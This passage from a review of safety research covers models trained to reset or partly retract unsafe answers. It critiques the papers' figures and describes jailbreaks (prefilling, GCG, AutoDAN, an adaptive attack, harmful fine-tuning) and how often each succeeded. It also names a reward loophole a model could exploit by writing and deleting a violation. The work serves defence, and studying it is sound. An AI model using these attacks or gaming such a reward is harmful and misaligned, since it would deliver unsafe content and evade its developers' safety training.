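| Llama-3-8B | Baseline, supervised and DPO | 5.2% | n/a | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reset, supervised and DPO | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

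With DPO, the reset version of Llama gave about 15 unsafe answers, compared with 54 for the baseline. Gemma's unsafe answers fell from about 112 to 63, mostly because of improvement on one collection, StrongREJECT. On SimpleSafetyTests, the reset version of Gemma gave 8 unsafe answers and the baseline gave 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. Helpfulness fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Llama, so there is no consistent sign that resetting makes models less helpful.

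The preprint's abstract gives Llama's improvement as 6.1% to 1.5%, or "four times more safe", and Zhang and colleagues kept those figures in the published abstract. However, the tables in both versions give a baseline of 5.2% or 5.3%, so the improvement is about 3.5-fold. The 6.1% may be a copying error, since it is Gemma's rate with resets.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to filter the training data, select the unsafe openings and score the results. Any type of harmful text it misses is absent from both the training openings and the count of unsafe answers. The true rates of unsafe answers could therefore be higher for all the models, and the reset models had more training guided by this classifier. The researchers report no check by human raters.

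Supervised training alone barely helped because the models rarely reset. The Llama model reset about twice in 1,033 answers, while about 50 of its answers were unsafe. It had learned the action, though, since it reset 67% of the time when the test program supplied an agreeable opening to the answer. It therefore reset far more often after planted mistakes than after its own. The openings in the training data came from answers in HH-RLHF, not from the models in training, so they resemble an opening supplied by the test program more than they resemble the model's own unsafe text. The requests that the model answers unsafely may also be the ones whose danger it recognizes least.

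DPO raised the reset rate to 50–60% using the same source of unsafe answers, so the increase did not require training on the models' own mistakes. Unlike supervised training, DPO also lowers the probability of continuing the unsafe answer, which makes a reset more likely. This is a plausible reason for the increase, but no experiment isolates its effect.

### False undos and delay

Llama reset in about 515 of its 1,033 answers, although the baseline gave only 54 unsafe answers. The two numbers are not comparable, because the reset model may start unsafe answers more often than the baseline does. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high reset rates that some resets discard safe text, but they do not count them.

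In one of the paper's printed examples, the model refused a request, reset, and refused again. In another, which the paper describes as a correct reset from an unsafe answer, the discarded text only suggested that the user write the requested tutorial themselves. In a third, the model failed to reset and wrote a long threatening message. In a fourth, it reset after the single word "Sure".

The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Together with the false undos, this suggests that they respond partly to the request and not only to what they have written. Resets appear only in the safety examples, so the models could have learned this in training. A needless reset on a harmful request does little damage, because one refusal replaces another. But a model that resets mainly because the request looks dangerous has not learned to recognize unsafe text in general.

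On the harmful requests, resets made the user wait about one second longer on average for the first token that wasn't discarded, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary requests, the added wait was small and the number of useful tokens per second hardly changed.

The one-second figure is probably too low for a real chatbot. Most chatbots display each token as the model writes it, so the user would see the unsafe text before a reset removed it. To prevent that, the system would have to hold back every answer until it was complete, because a reset can come at any point. The user would then wait as long as the model takes to write the whole answer.

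A provider can reduce the number of resets by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by about 150. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this removed most of the delay and left safety about the same, so many of the resets it prevented were probably unnecessary. Subtracting 20 divides the odds by nearly 500 million, which should remove almost all resets. This doubled the rate of unsafe answers to roughly 3%, still below the baseline's 5.2%, so part of the safety gain seems to come from better first attempts. The DPO pairs never directly penalize an unsafe opening, but they make unsafe continuations less likely, and this may carry over to openings.

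### Repeated sampling

Greedy decoding makes a model look safer than it is in ordinary use, where the program draws tokens at random. Sampling from each model's unmodified probabilities more than doubled the baselines' unsafe rates but raised the reset models' rates only a little.

| Model | Greedy | One random sample | At least one unsafe in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, baseline | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
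| Gemma-2-2B, reset | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, reset | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

A model that normally refuses will occasionally sample a compliant first word by chance. The reset model can then discard the answer and start over, whereas the baseline has to continue from that word.

Zhang and colleagues also let the baselines write two answers and kept the safer one, which requires a separate safety classifier. The reset models were still safer with a single attempt. The comparison is useful because a provider could use the extra computation for either method. A baseline that refuses whenever the classifier flags its answer would also have been useful, but with Llama Guard 2 as both filter and judge, it would have scored perfectly by construction.

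The last column of the table represents a user who repeats a request up to ten times, until an answer is unsafe. If each of Llama's ten samples had an independent 2.8% chance of being unsafe, 25% of requests would get at least one unsafe answer. The actual figure is 16%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain requests. Even so, by repeating requests, a user with no special skill would get an unsafe answer to about one harmful request in six from Llama and two in five from Gemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from what users would expect of a safe model.

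### Resistance to deliberate attacks

An attacker can do more than ask repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of getting past a model's safety training, usually called jailbreaks:

- In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, and the model has to continue it.
- GCG is an automated search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes an unsafe answer more likely when added to the request.
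- AutoDAN is an automated search that rewrites jailbreak prompts originally composed by people. The results are long and read like ordinary language.
- The adaptive attack is a version of GCG that Zhang and colleagues designed to prevent resets as well. It had about four times the usual computing time.

They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, but can reach the target only through the provider's interface. The interface protects the reset token, so users can't put it in a prompt or change its probability. The defense depends on this assumption, because a user who could suppress the token could stop the model from resetting.

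*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) trains a model to mark harmful text with a special token. The provider reads and filters these tokens before the user sees the answer. The paper states that the method is not meant for attackers who have the model's weights. Resets rely on a similar arrangement and have the same limit. The model does not erase the abandoned text itself, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read it.

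The next table gives the attack success rate (the share of attempts that end in an unsafe final answer), with the reset rate in parentheses. GCG and AutoDAN need a lot of computing time, so Zhang and colleagues ran them on a random sample of 200 requests.

| Attack | Model | Baseline with DPO | Reset, supervised only | Reset with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Gemma | 50.4% | 22.7% (56.7%) | 11.6% (92.7%) |
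| Prefilling | Llama | 85.0% | 25.2% (66.7%) | 2.6% (98.9%) |
| GCG | Gemma | 77.0% | 69.5% (2.0%) | 32.0% (53.0%) |
| GCG | Llama | 62.5% | 60.5% (4.0%) | 16.5% (69.0%) |
| AutoDAN | Gemma | 82.0% | 74.0% (7.0%) | 60.0% (23.5%) |
| AutoDAN | Llama | 84.0% | 81.0% (5.0%) | 37.0% (84.5%) |
| Adaptive | Gemma | 82.0% | 80.0% (1.5%) | 27.5% (34.5%) |
| Adaptive | Llama | 73.0% | 74.0% (1.5%) | 21.0% (36.5%) |

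With DPO, resets lowered the success of every attack, often by a large margin. The protection was almost complete against prefilling and much weaker against AutoDAN.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the models resist these attacks "despite not being trained to do so". That is fair for GCG and AutoDAN but less so for prefilling, because a prefilled answer and every supervised training example both put an opening that the model did not write into its context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN succeeds because its prompts look nothing like the training requests. They offer a similar explanation for GCG, which was more successful than prefilling even though it has to get the model to write an opening that prefilling supplies directly. GCG's gibberish string may push the model so far from familiar text that it no longer resets reliably.

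Llama's result under AutoDAN is also partly due to unsafe answers written after a reset. The model reset in 84.5% of cases, yet 37% of the final answers were unsafe. Only 15.5% of the answers had no reset, so at least 21.5% of all answers were unsafe after one. That is at least a quarter of the answers with a reset. The finding that answers after a reset are almost always safe therefore does not hold for this attack, which weakens the argument for allowing only one reset. The deceptive prompt and the abandoned answer both remain in the context after a reset, and either could explain the second failure.

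The provider could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets and ignoring whatever it writes next, an option Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote. With that rule, AutoDAN could have succeeded against Llama in at most 15.5% of cases. Every mistaken reset would also become a refusal, which seems acceptable if resets on ordinary requests are as rare as reported. The rule would help Gemma much less, since it reset in fewer than a quarter of its answers to AutoDAN.

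The adaptive attack did about as well as plain GCG. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that resets are hard to suppress, since the attack has to prevent one at every token. The attack cut Llama's reset rate from 69% to 36.5%, but at least 42.5% of Llama's answers were safe without any reset, compared with 27% for the baseline under the same attack. The search had to produce an unsafe answer and also prevent a reset, and the second task may often have made it fail at the first. AutoDAN, which does not account for resets, did better than the adaptive attack. An attack tailored to a defense should be at least as strong as a general one, so the adaptive figures are not a worst case. Zhang and colleagues write that all the models they tested are far from adequately robust.

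### Disguised requests and long answers

Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, tested the reset method against attackers who can fine-tune the model, a threat that Zhang and colleagues had set aside. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on a news classification task with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Afterwards, 13.7% of plain harmful requests succeeded. When the requests were disguised in one of three ways not included in the safety training, between 42.9% and 63.5% succeeded. Jiang and Pan's own method, which has the model itself judge the request and then, at intervals, its partial answer, kept the success rate between 0% and 13.3%.

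The test comes from researchers with a competing method, and they do not report how often the model reset, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning had made the model less likely to reset or the disguises had kept it from detecting the harm. The large gap between plain and disguised requests is similar to the gap between prefilling and AutoDAN, though. In a related experiment, Jiang and Pan found that a separate classifier using a language model's internal state identified nearly all the disguised requests as harmful. The network contained the information needed to identify these requests, but the defenses they tested did not use it well.

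All these tests use requests the model should refuse, so a reset discards little of value. A reset discards more when a long, useful answer contains one unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) gives the example of several pages of correct code with a single offensive comment, where a reset would discard all the code. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) adds that models trained to reset do poorly when the harmful text appears late in an answer.

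## Removing only the unsafe part of an answer

A partial retraction removes one marked stretch of an answer and keeps the rest. This requires more of the model than a reset does, because the model has to find where the unsafe passage begins and then write something that continues from the text before it. A refusal is usually enough after a reset, but it would make no sense in the middle of a useful answer.

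In *BSAFE* (short for Backtracking for Safety), Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to remove only the unsafe part of an answer. Much of the harm they target appears in answers to innocent questions, such as a biased remark in an explanation of what makes a good leader.

### Copying a passage in order to delete it

After writing an unsafe passage, a BSAFE model writes a backtrack token and copies the passage word for word to identify the text to delete. It then writes a replace token, a safe replacement, and the rest of the answer.

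Each safety policy can have its own version of these tokens, such as one pair for toxicity and another for bias. A provider can then raise or lower the logit of one policy's backtrack token, as Zhang and colleagues did with the reset token, without affecting the other policies. Sel and colleagues suggest this control for cases such as a medical researcher for whom a rule against medical information is too strict, but they report no test of it.

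The researchers used Gemma 2 27B to write 128,000 questions with answers for training. Each answer starts normally, then includes one or more harmful sentences in the same style, each followed by a correction. The harm can be very slight. In one sample the researchers gave Gemma to imitate, the harmful sentence about a good leader is "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They are". The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions and math problems so that the model trained on this data would not learn to correct every answer.

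The loss used by Sel and colleagues trains the model to write harmful text after the backtrack token, because the copy of the harmful passage there is a training target. They write that the loss does not train the model to generate harmful passages, but that can be true only of a passage's first appearance.

### How BSAFE did on prefilled answers

In the main test, which used prefilling, the model had to continue 100 partial answers that each began with helpful text and broke off partway into a harmful passage. A second test used HEx-PHI, a public set of 300 harmful requests. Google's Gemini 2.0 judged the results. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Ordinary" means a model trained to follow instructions but not to backtrack.

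| Model | Own test, ordinary | Own test, BSAFE | HEx-PHI, ordinary | HEx-PHI, BSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 6 | 63.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 9 | 61.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 1B | 69 | 7 | 77.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | 66 | 7 | 71.3 | 6.0 |

The first test favors BSAFE because the test's answers are laid out like the training data up to the point where the model takes over. The gains are just as large on HEx-PHI, which is more independent. Neither test shows how often the models used the backtrack token. Some of the test openings may stop before anything harmful appears, and a model can pass those by continuing harmlessly.

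On the first test, Sel and colleagues also tried a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to reset. Its attack success rate was 45%, only slightly better than the ordinary model's 52%. This supports their claim that resetting fails when harm appears late, but it isn't a test of Zhang and colleagues' best models. Sel and colleagues attribute the reset method to a different group and give no details of the training. If that training used only harmful requests, as reset training normally does, a single biased sentence in a harmless answer would be unfamiliar to the model.

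The abstract also claims "minimal impact to efficiency", but the paper reports no timings or token counts. As evidence that BSAFE preserves other abilities, the paper reports that scores on two sets of math problems changed by at most half a point. The BSAFE training mix included the training sections of both sets, so these scores were the least likely to fall.

### Using the backtrack token to protect later fine-tuning

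Fine-tuning on new data can undo a model's safety training, sometimes by accident. Sel and colleagues use the backtrack tokens to limit this. At each position in the new data, they measure the total probability that the original BSAFE model gives to backtracking. If it is above 1%, they train the model to keep its backtracking behavior instead of training it to predict the next token in the data.

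Sel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful examples, 25 times over, and compared their method with an earlier one that protects only the first few tokens of an answer. On HEx-PHI without prefilling, attack success rates were 3.3% for the new method and 5.3% for the earlier one. With prefilling, the rates were 7.7% and 80.3%. On their own prefilled test, they were 12% and 28%. The new method works only if the provider controls the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the weights can choose a different loss.

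The printed formula has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. At a protected position, the program maximizes

$$\sum_{p \in B} \pi_{\text{ref}}(p) \log \pi_\theta(p)$$

where B is the set of backtrack tokens, π_ref is the original model and π_θ is the one in training. The sum leaves out all other tokens, so it is largest when the new model puts its entire probability on backtracking, even where the original would have backtracked only 2% of the time. The push is weak when the original probability is small, but it always goes in the same direction. It could make false undos more common, and the experiment doesn't count them.

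### Deleting by count

Several of the same researchers revised the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. In the new method, called RLBF, the model writes a category token instead of the copy. This token names the type of violation, and a single token that means "backtrack by X tokens" follows it, where X is a whole number. The model then continues the answer.

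Suppose a model is explaining how to dispose of old electronics. It writes 120 acceptable tokens, then a 12-token claim that batteries can go in the household trash. Next it writes a category token for dangerous advice and a token for "backtrack by 12", and finishes with 80 more acceptable tokens. The program that handles the output removes the claim and both special tokens, so the user receives 200 tokens.

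The next table compares how many tokens a model must generate to reach the same 200-token answer with each undo action. The counts are for a model that retracts the claim as soon as it has written it and, after a reset, rewrites the whole answer.

| Undo action | Tokens generated | Tokens the user does not get | Tokens left in the model's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve backspaces | 224 | 24 | 200 |
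| Backtrack by 12 | 214 | 14 | 214 |
| BSAFE's copy and replacement | 226 | 26 | 226 |
| Reset | 333 | 133 | 333 |

Counting takes the least compute, but it leaves the deleted claim in the model's context. The output handler edits only what the user sees, not the model's stored results. The new text must therefore continue from the 120th token even though the claim after that token is still in context. As with a reset, keeping the claim in context could help or harm the new text.

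Counting tokens is also more error-prone than copying text. If the model writes 10 instead of 12, the first two tokens of the claim stay in the answer, and if it writes 14, it deletes two good tokens. With backspaces, the model can check the remaining text after each deletion, but with a count it must choose the full length at once.

The handler can show text to the user almost as the model writes it if it holds back a small buffer, at least as long as the longest deletion allowed. With a buffer of 50 tokens, the user reads 50 tokens behind the model. If the model detects a violation 60 tokens after it starts, the first 10 tokens of the violation are already on the screen. A reset needs a buffer as long as the answer.

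### Inserting violations into good answers

Training on BSAFE's data lowered the quality of chat answers, which the math scores had not shown. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* compares a model trained on data made in BSAFE's way with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With Gemini 2.0 as the judge, the BSAFE-style model won only 28.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

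The researchers blame generic questions and weak answers. In BSAFE's scheme, one model generates the question, answer, harmful text and correction together. The samples it imitates are also carelessly written. One contains the ungrammatical correction "Meanwhile, in the Philippines may incorporate a mix".

Their replacement, BSAFE+, starts with a real question and a good answer from the model they will train. They then prompt a model to continue part of that answer with a harmless-looking transition and a violation that fits the context. Because the original answer is complete, the researchers know exactly where the violation starts and what should follow it. The continuation is also in the trained model's style. With this data, the win rate was 49.4%.

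That is a large improvement, but the win rates don't show which difference between the two schemes caused it. BSAFE+ has better questions, inserts its violations differently, and uses answers from the model being trained instead of from Gemma 2 27B. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers can change its style and quality even if those answers contain no violations.

The formula for supervised training in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* contains a puzzle. Write x for the request, a for the good text before the insertion, v for the violation, b for the rest of the good answer, C for the category token and K for the backtrack command. The loss as printed is

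$$L = -\log p(C\,K\,b \mid x\,a)$$

The violation v is missing. Taken literally, this would train the model to issue a backtrack command after perfectly good text, and the command would delete the end of a. The likely intention is

$$L = -\log p(C\,K\,b \mid x\,a\,v)$$

which has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' supervised loss for resets.

One sentence in the paper supports the literal reading, because it describes the violations as "effectively replaced" by the command and the safe continuation. The evidence against that reading is stronger. BSAFE's printed formula also leaves the harmful passage out of the context, but its diagram of a training example includes the passage, so the omission may be notational shorthand. A model that had learned to delete good text would also be unlikely to match the ordinary model's quality, and a model that had never seen a violation before the command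 would be unlikely to retract the violations inserted in the tests below.

### What the rewards favor

After supervised training, the RLBF model writes its own answers. A second language model, the critic, marks where any violations begin and end. The whole answer then receives one reward.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer with no undo | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and left it in | −1 |
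| Removed text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Removed a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Removed a violation but continued with unsafe, incoherent or useless text | −0.2 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same request and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A clean answer and a well-repaired one both earn +1, so GRPO has no reason to prefer either. Avoiding the violation pays only because repairs can fail. If the model always notices a violation and its repair succeeds with probability s, the average reward after a violation is

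$$s - 0.2(1-s) = 1.2s - 0.2$$

A clean answer is then worth 1.2(1−s) more, where s is the fraction of repairs that succeed. The difference is 0.12 when 90% of repairs succeed and 0.012 when 99% do, so the incentive to avoid violations shrinks as the model gets better at removing them.

The researchers say the reward encourages the model to avoid states that lead to violations, which is true only to this extent. They also describe an extra penalty for reproducing violations from the supervised data. This penalty would favor avoidance, at least of similar passages, but they list several ways to apply it without saying which they used.

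This scheme penalizes false undos heavily. Compared with a clean answer, the penalty is 1.5 for removing acceptable text and 2 for leaving a violation in. A model that always repairs well, and whose answer is otherwise safe, should therefore delete a doubtful passage only if the chance that it is a violation exceeds 1.5/3.5, or about 43%. For a dangerous topic, a provider may well want the model to delete at a much lower probability, and one way to do this would be to raise the logit of that category's token.

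The last row of the table has a loophole. An unsafe answer normally earns −1, but it earns −0.2 if the model first writes another violation and removes it. A model that cannot produce a safe answer to some request would therefore earn a higher reward if it wrote and deleted another violation before giving the unsafe answer. The low attack success rates below suggest that this did not become common.

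All of this depends on the critic, which the researchers found to be 97.6% to 98.0% accurate on 100 hand-made examples, using three different prompts. But every example seems to contain a violation, since they class 43 violations as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, for a total of 100. The test therefore measures how many violations the critic misses, but not how often it flags acceptable text. Such false alarms matter because they would reward the model for deleting good passages.

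The critic's instructions also define violations broadly. In one sample judgment, the critic marks "She often collaborates" in a description of a registered nurse and changes "She" to "They". Many readers would call removing that sentence a false undo.

### What reinforcement learning added

The tests compare RLBF with BSAFE+, which has only the supervised phase, and with three methods that have no undo action: the ordinary instruction-tuned model, the same kind of model after conventional reinforcement learning, and Circuit Breakers, which interferes with a model's internal state when the model is about to write something harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Ranges span the results for five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, each with up to nine billion parameters.

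| Test | Ordinary | Conventional RL | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text inserted mid-answer (LMSYS) | 68–81 | 61–72 | 13–18 | 3–6 | 3–7 |
| Plain harmful requests (LMSYS) | 24–28 | 22–25 | 17–21 | 14–17 | 1–2 |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 62.6 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 38.3 | 13.4 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Altered sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 81.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
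| Altered sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 51.7 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Reinforcement learning did not improve the results on text inserted by an attacker, where BSAFE+ and RLBF both average 4.6% across the five models. Such text is very similar to the violations in the supervised data, so the models had little left to learn from reinforcement learning.

On plain requests, where the model has to catch its own violations, reinforcement learning cut the attack success rate by 13 points or more. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern after supervised training. Their models often reset after a prefilled opening but almost never after text they had generated themselves. RLBF addressed this problem by training the model on its own answers.

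The other four rows fit this explanation less well. With GCG or altered sampling settings, the model also writes the unsafe text itself, yet BSAFE+ alone reduced attack success rates to between 1% and 7%. Reinforcement learning then lowered them by at most two points. On HEx-PHI, the drops of 1.3 and 1.4 points each equal about four requests if the tests used all 300. The researchers trained each model only once because repeated runs were too expensive, so differences this small could be due to chance.

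Oddly, BSAFE+ failed more often on plain requests than under attack. Perhaps the LMSYS requests produce milder violations that are harder to recognize, while the attack benchmarks contain requests for flagrant ones, but the paper does not test this.

It is also unclear which undo command the BSAFE+ models used. The paper presents BSAFE+ as training data for the new command, but one of its two reasons for RLBF's advantage is that counting is simpler than BSAFE's older sequence. If the BSAFE+ models still used that sequence, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

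RLBF had almost no effect on general ability, changing the scores of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B by at most 0.3 points on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math. These benchmarks give a model few occasions to retract anything, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the models wrongly undo text on sensitive but legitimate topics.

### Avoiding violations or only removing them

The researchers' second explanation for RLBF's advantage is that reinforcement learning also taught the model to avoid violations. In an experiment relevant to this explanation, they blocked the undo tokens while the model answered plain harmful requests. The baseline scores match those of the smallest Llama model.

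| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% |
| Conventional RL | 22% |
| BSAFE+ | 14% |
| RLBF | 1% |
| RLBF, undo blocked in the middle of the answer | 7% |
| RLBF, undo blocked throughout | 18% |

Without its undo tokens, RLBF was only six points safer than the ordinary model and four points safer than conventional reinforcement learning. So it still began unsafe answers fairly often, and most of its safety came from removing them. This is expected because the reward was the same for a repaired answer as for a clean one. A user who could suppress the undo tokens would therefore get back most of the unsafe answers.

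The 7% figure bears on the case for partial retraction. The undo tokens contributed 17 points, and 11 of those remained when the program blocked the tokens only in the middle of the answer. Those 11 points came from retractions elsewhere, presumably mostly near the start, where there is little good text to save and a reset would have worked about as well.

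## Recovering without a learned undo action

Most of RLBF's safety benefit came from removing unsafe text the model had begun to write. A model can also recover without deleting anything, by stopping partway through an unsafe answer and refusing to continue. Alternatively, a separate program can check the text and return the model to an earlier point, which requires no training of the model. Both alternatives help separate the benefit of deleting a mistake from the benefit of noticing it.

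### Refusing partway through an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, the 330 harmful requests in their version of HEx-PHI. It answered 68.6% of them harmfully. When they forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The safety-trained chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, but when the researchers started its answers with harmful text, it answered harmfully more than half the time.

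Their explanation is the one Section 1 gave for behavioural cloning. Human writers don't produce examples in which a model starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach recovery either, because a model that always refuses at once never reaches the states where it would need to recover.

Qi and colleagues filled it with what they call safety recovery examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, training used the refusal alone. Otherwise it kept the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and put the refusal straight after them, often in mid-sentence. Write x for the request, h for the harmful answer, k for the number of tokens kept and r for the refusal. The safety part of the loss is

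$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r \mid x\,h_{\le k})\big]$$

This is almost exactly Zhang and colleagues' supervised loss without the reset token. To keep the model useful, Qi and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to ordinary instructions, with answers written by the original model. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
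| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Altered sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Altered sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model became slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

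The prefilled openings in those four rows are all shorter than the longest ones in training, so they don't test whether a model can recover from longer ones. The GCG results are more impressive, because supervised training without a reset token cut the attack's success by half or more, while the same kind of training with the token had hardly any effect. But Zhang and colleagues started from base models, while Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused almost every plain request and only had to learn to use that refusal in a new place.

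Other work tries to extend safety training beyond the opening of an answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) uses an approach called decoupled refusal training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a staged form of preference training and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The harmful continuations therefore became less likely, but this measure doesn't show how often the models wrote a refusal instead.

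### Teaching the model to turn back early

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, first measured how often existing chat models abandon a harmful answer on their own after starting it. They prefilled the model's answer with the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful response, sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens, and had GPT-4o judge whether each corrected course.

Recovery rates varied widely across the ten models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered 96% of the time and Phi-3 Small 89%. Qwen2 7B recovered 85% of the time, but the much larger 72B version did so only 18% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that some models finish the harmful part and then add a warning, but the 32-token limit excludes these cases.

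Judging by Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score, it seems that thorough safety training can provide much of the protection against prefilling that Zhang and colleagues obtained with resets. Their baseline, trained from the base version of the same model, gave in to 85% of prefilled requests, though the two tests used different requests and judges.

To improve the weaker models, Xu and colleagues built 750,000 preference pairs from 50,000 harmful requests. They cut each harmful answer at punctuation marks about one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and let Llama-2-7B-Chat finish the correction. Human raters judged 98% of 200 sampled corrections successful. For each request, the researchers ranked a fully safe answer first, then the four corrected answers from earliest to latest correction, and the uncorrected harmful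 answer last. These six answers give 15 pairs per request, and the researchers trained on all of them with DPO.

In five of the 15 pairs, the preferred answer is the safe one, so training on them directly discourages the model from starting a harmful answer. None of Zhang and colleagues' pairs for the reset token did this.

In principle, the ranking could also make a model less likely to stop late in a harmful answer. The answer that turns back after four fifths is preferred in one pair and rejected in four. DPO lowers the probability of everything in a rejected answer after the point where it diverges from the preferred one, including the late refusal. The measurements don't show this effect. After harmful openings of up to 60 tokens, words typical of refusals became more probable, especially beyond 30 tokens. However, four fifths of a long answer may lie well beyond that range.

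The next table shows the results in percent. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and CipherChat conducts the conversation in a cipher.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After | Qwen2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations that turn back | 61.6 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| GCG success | 71.0 | 38.6 | 66.7 | 46.0 |
| PAIR success | 10 | 8 | 26 | 25 |
| AutoDAN success | 54 | 52 | 98 | 97 |
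| CipherChat success | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's ability to correct course directly makes it more resistant to attacks. The Qwen2 results support this only weakly, because the model's rate of correcting course rose by just 1.4 points while GCG's success rate fell by more than 20. The preference pairs that favor a fully safe answer are a likelier cause of that drop. AutoDAN, which was also the most successful attack against models trained to reset with DPO, worked almost as often as before. All four CipherChat figures are multiples of 25, so that test may have been very small.

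The paper reports a loss in general ability of under 1%. That holds for most of the eight benchmarks, but Llama's score on grade-school math fell by 1.1 points. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, Qwen2's score fell from 8.41 to 7.95, while Llama's rose from 6.27 to 6.93.

### What a perfect checker can do

A program that sends the model back needs some way to judge unfinished text. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, call this a process verifier. Their theory assumes a perfect one, which takes a partial text and returns 1 if some continuation would satisfy the requirements and 0 if none would.

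Their simplest example shows how many tokens this can save. Suppose the only valid output is a row of ten zeros, and the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. A program that can check only finished rows needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 tokens. With a process verifier, it can reject each 1 as soon as it appears, so it needs an average of two draws per position, or 20 tokens. For a row of length D, the averages are D·2^D tokens without the process verifier and 2D with it.

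The program in this example never deletes more than the last token. Longer deletions may still be needed even with a perfect verifier, which accepts a text only if a valid ending exists, because the model may be unable to write that ending. Botta and colleagues state that such a verifier solves the task with at most one check per vocabulary entry at each position, but they define it by the task's requirements alone.

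A two-bit version of the construction in their first theorem illustrates this. A string is valid if it has an even number of ones, so the valid strings are 00 and 11. The model picks the first bit at random and always generates 0 second. If the first bit is 1, the verifier accepts it because 11 would be valid, but the model then adds 0, and the verifier rejects 10. Redrawing only the last token repeats this forever, while deleting both tokens gives an even chance of reaching 00. In the full theorem, only one of 2^(D−1) openings leads to a valid string the model can generate, and this verifier doesn't help find it. Real language models give every token some probability, so they can't get stuck permanently, but they can need a great many draws to recover.

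A second theorem concerns requirements that are easy to check on a finished text but hard to satisfy. It uses the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which one must choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A perfect process verifier would make that task easy, but only because the verifier would be solving the NP-hard problem itself. Neither theorem covers deleting several tokens, which Botta and colleagues support with experiments instead.

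### How far back to go

In their first experiment, Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, 32 characters long. It made no errors on ordinary strings, so they had it complete strings that began with unusually many square brackets. They collected 441 of the model's failures and trained the verifier on these and an equal number of correct strings. The verifier, a single linear layer that takes the model's internal state as input, was about 93% accurate.

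When the verifier rejects a text, the program deletes the last B tokens, rewrites them by choosing the most probable token at each step, and returns to normal sampling. It can do this a limited number of times per answer. The researchers first tested deletion alone by forcing it at places where the model was known to have failed.

| Tokens deleted | Correct strings |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
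| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

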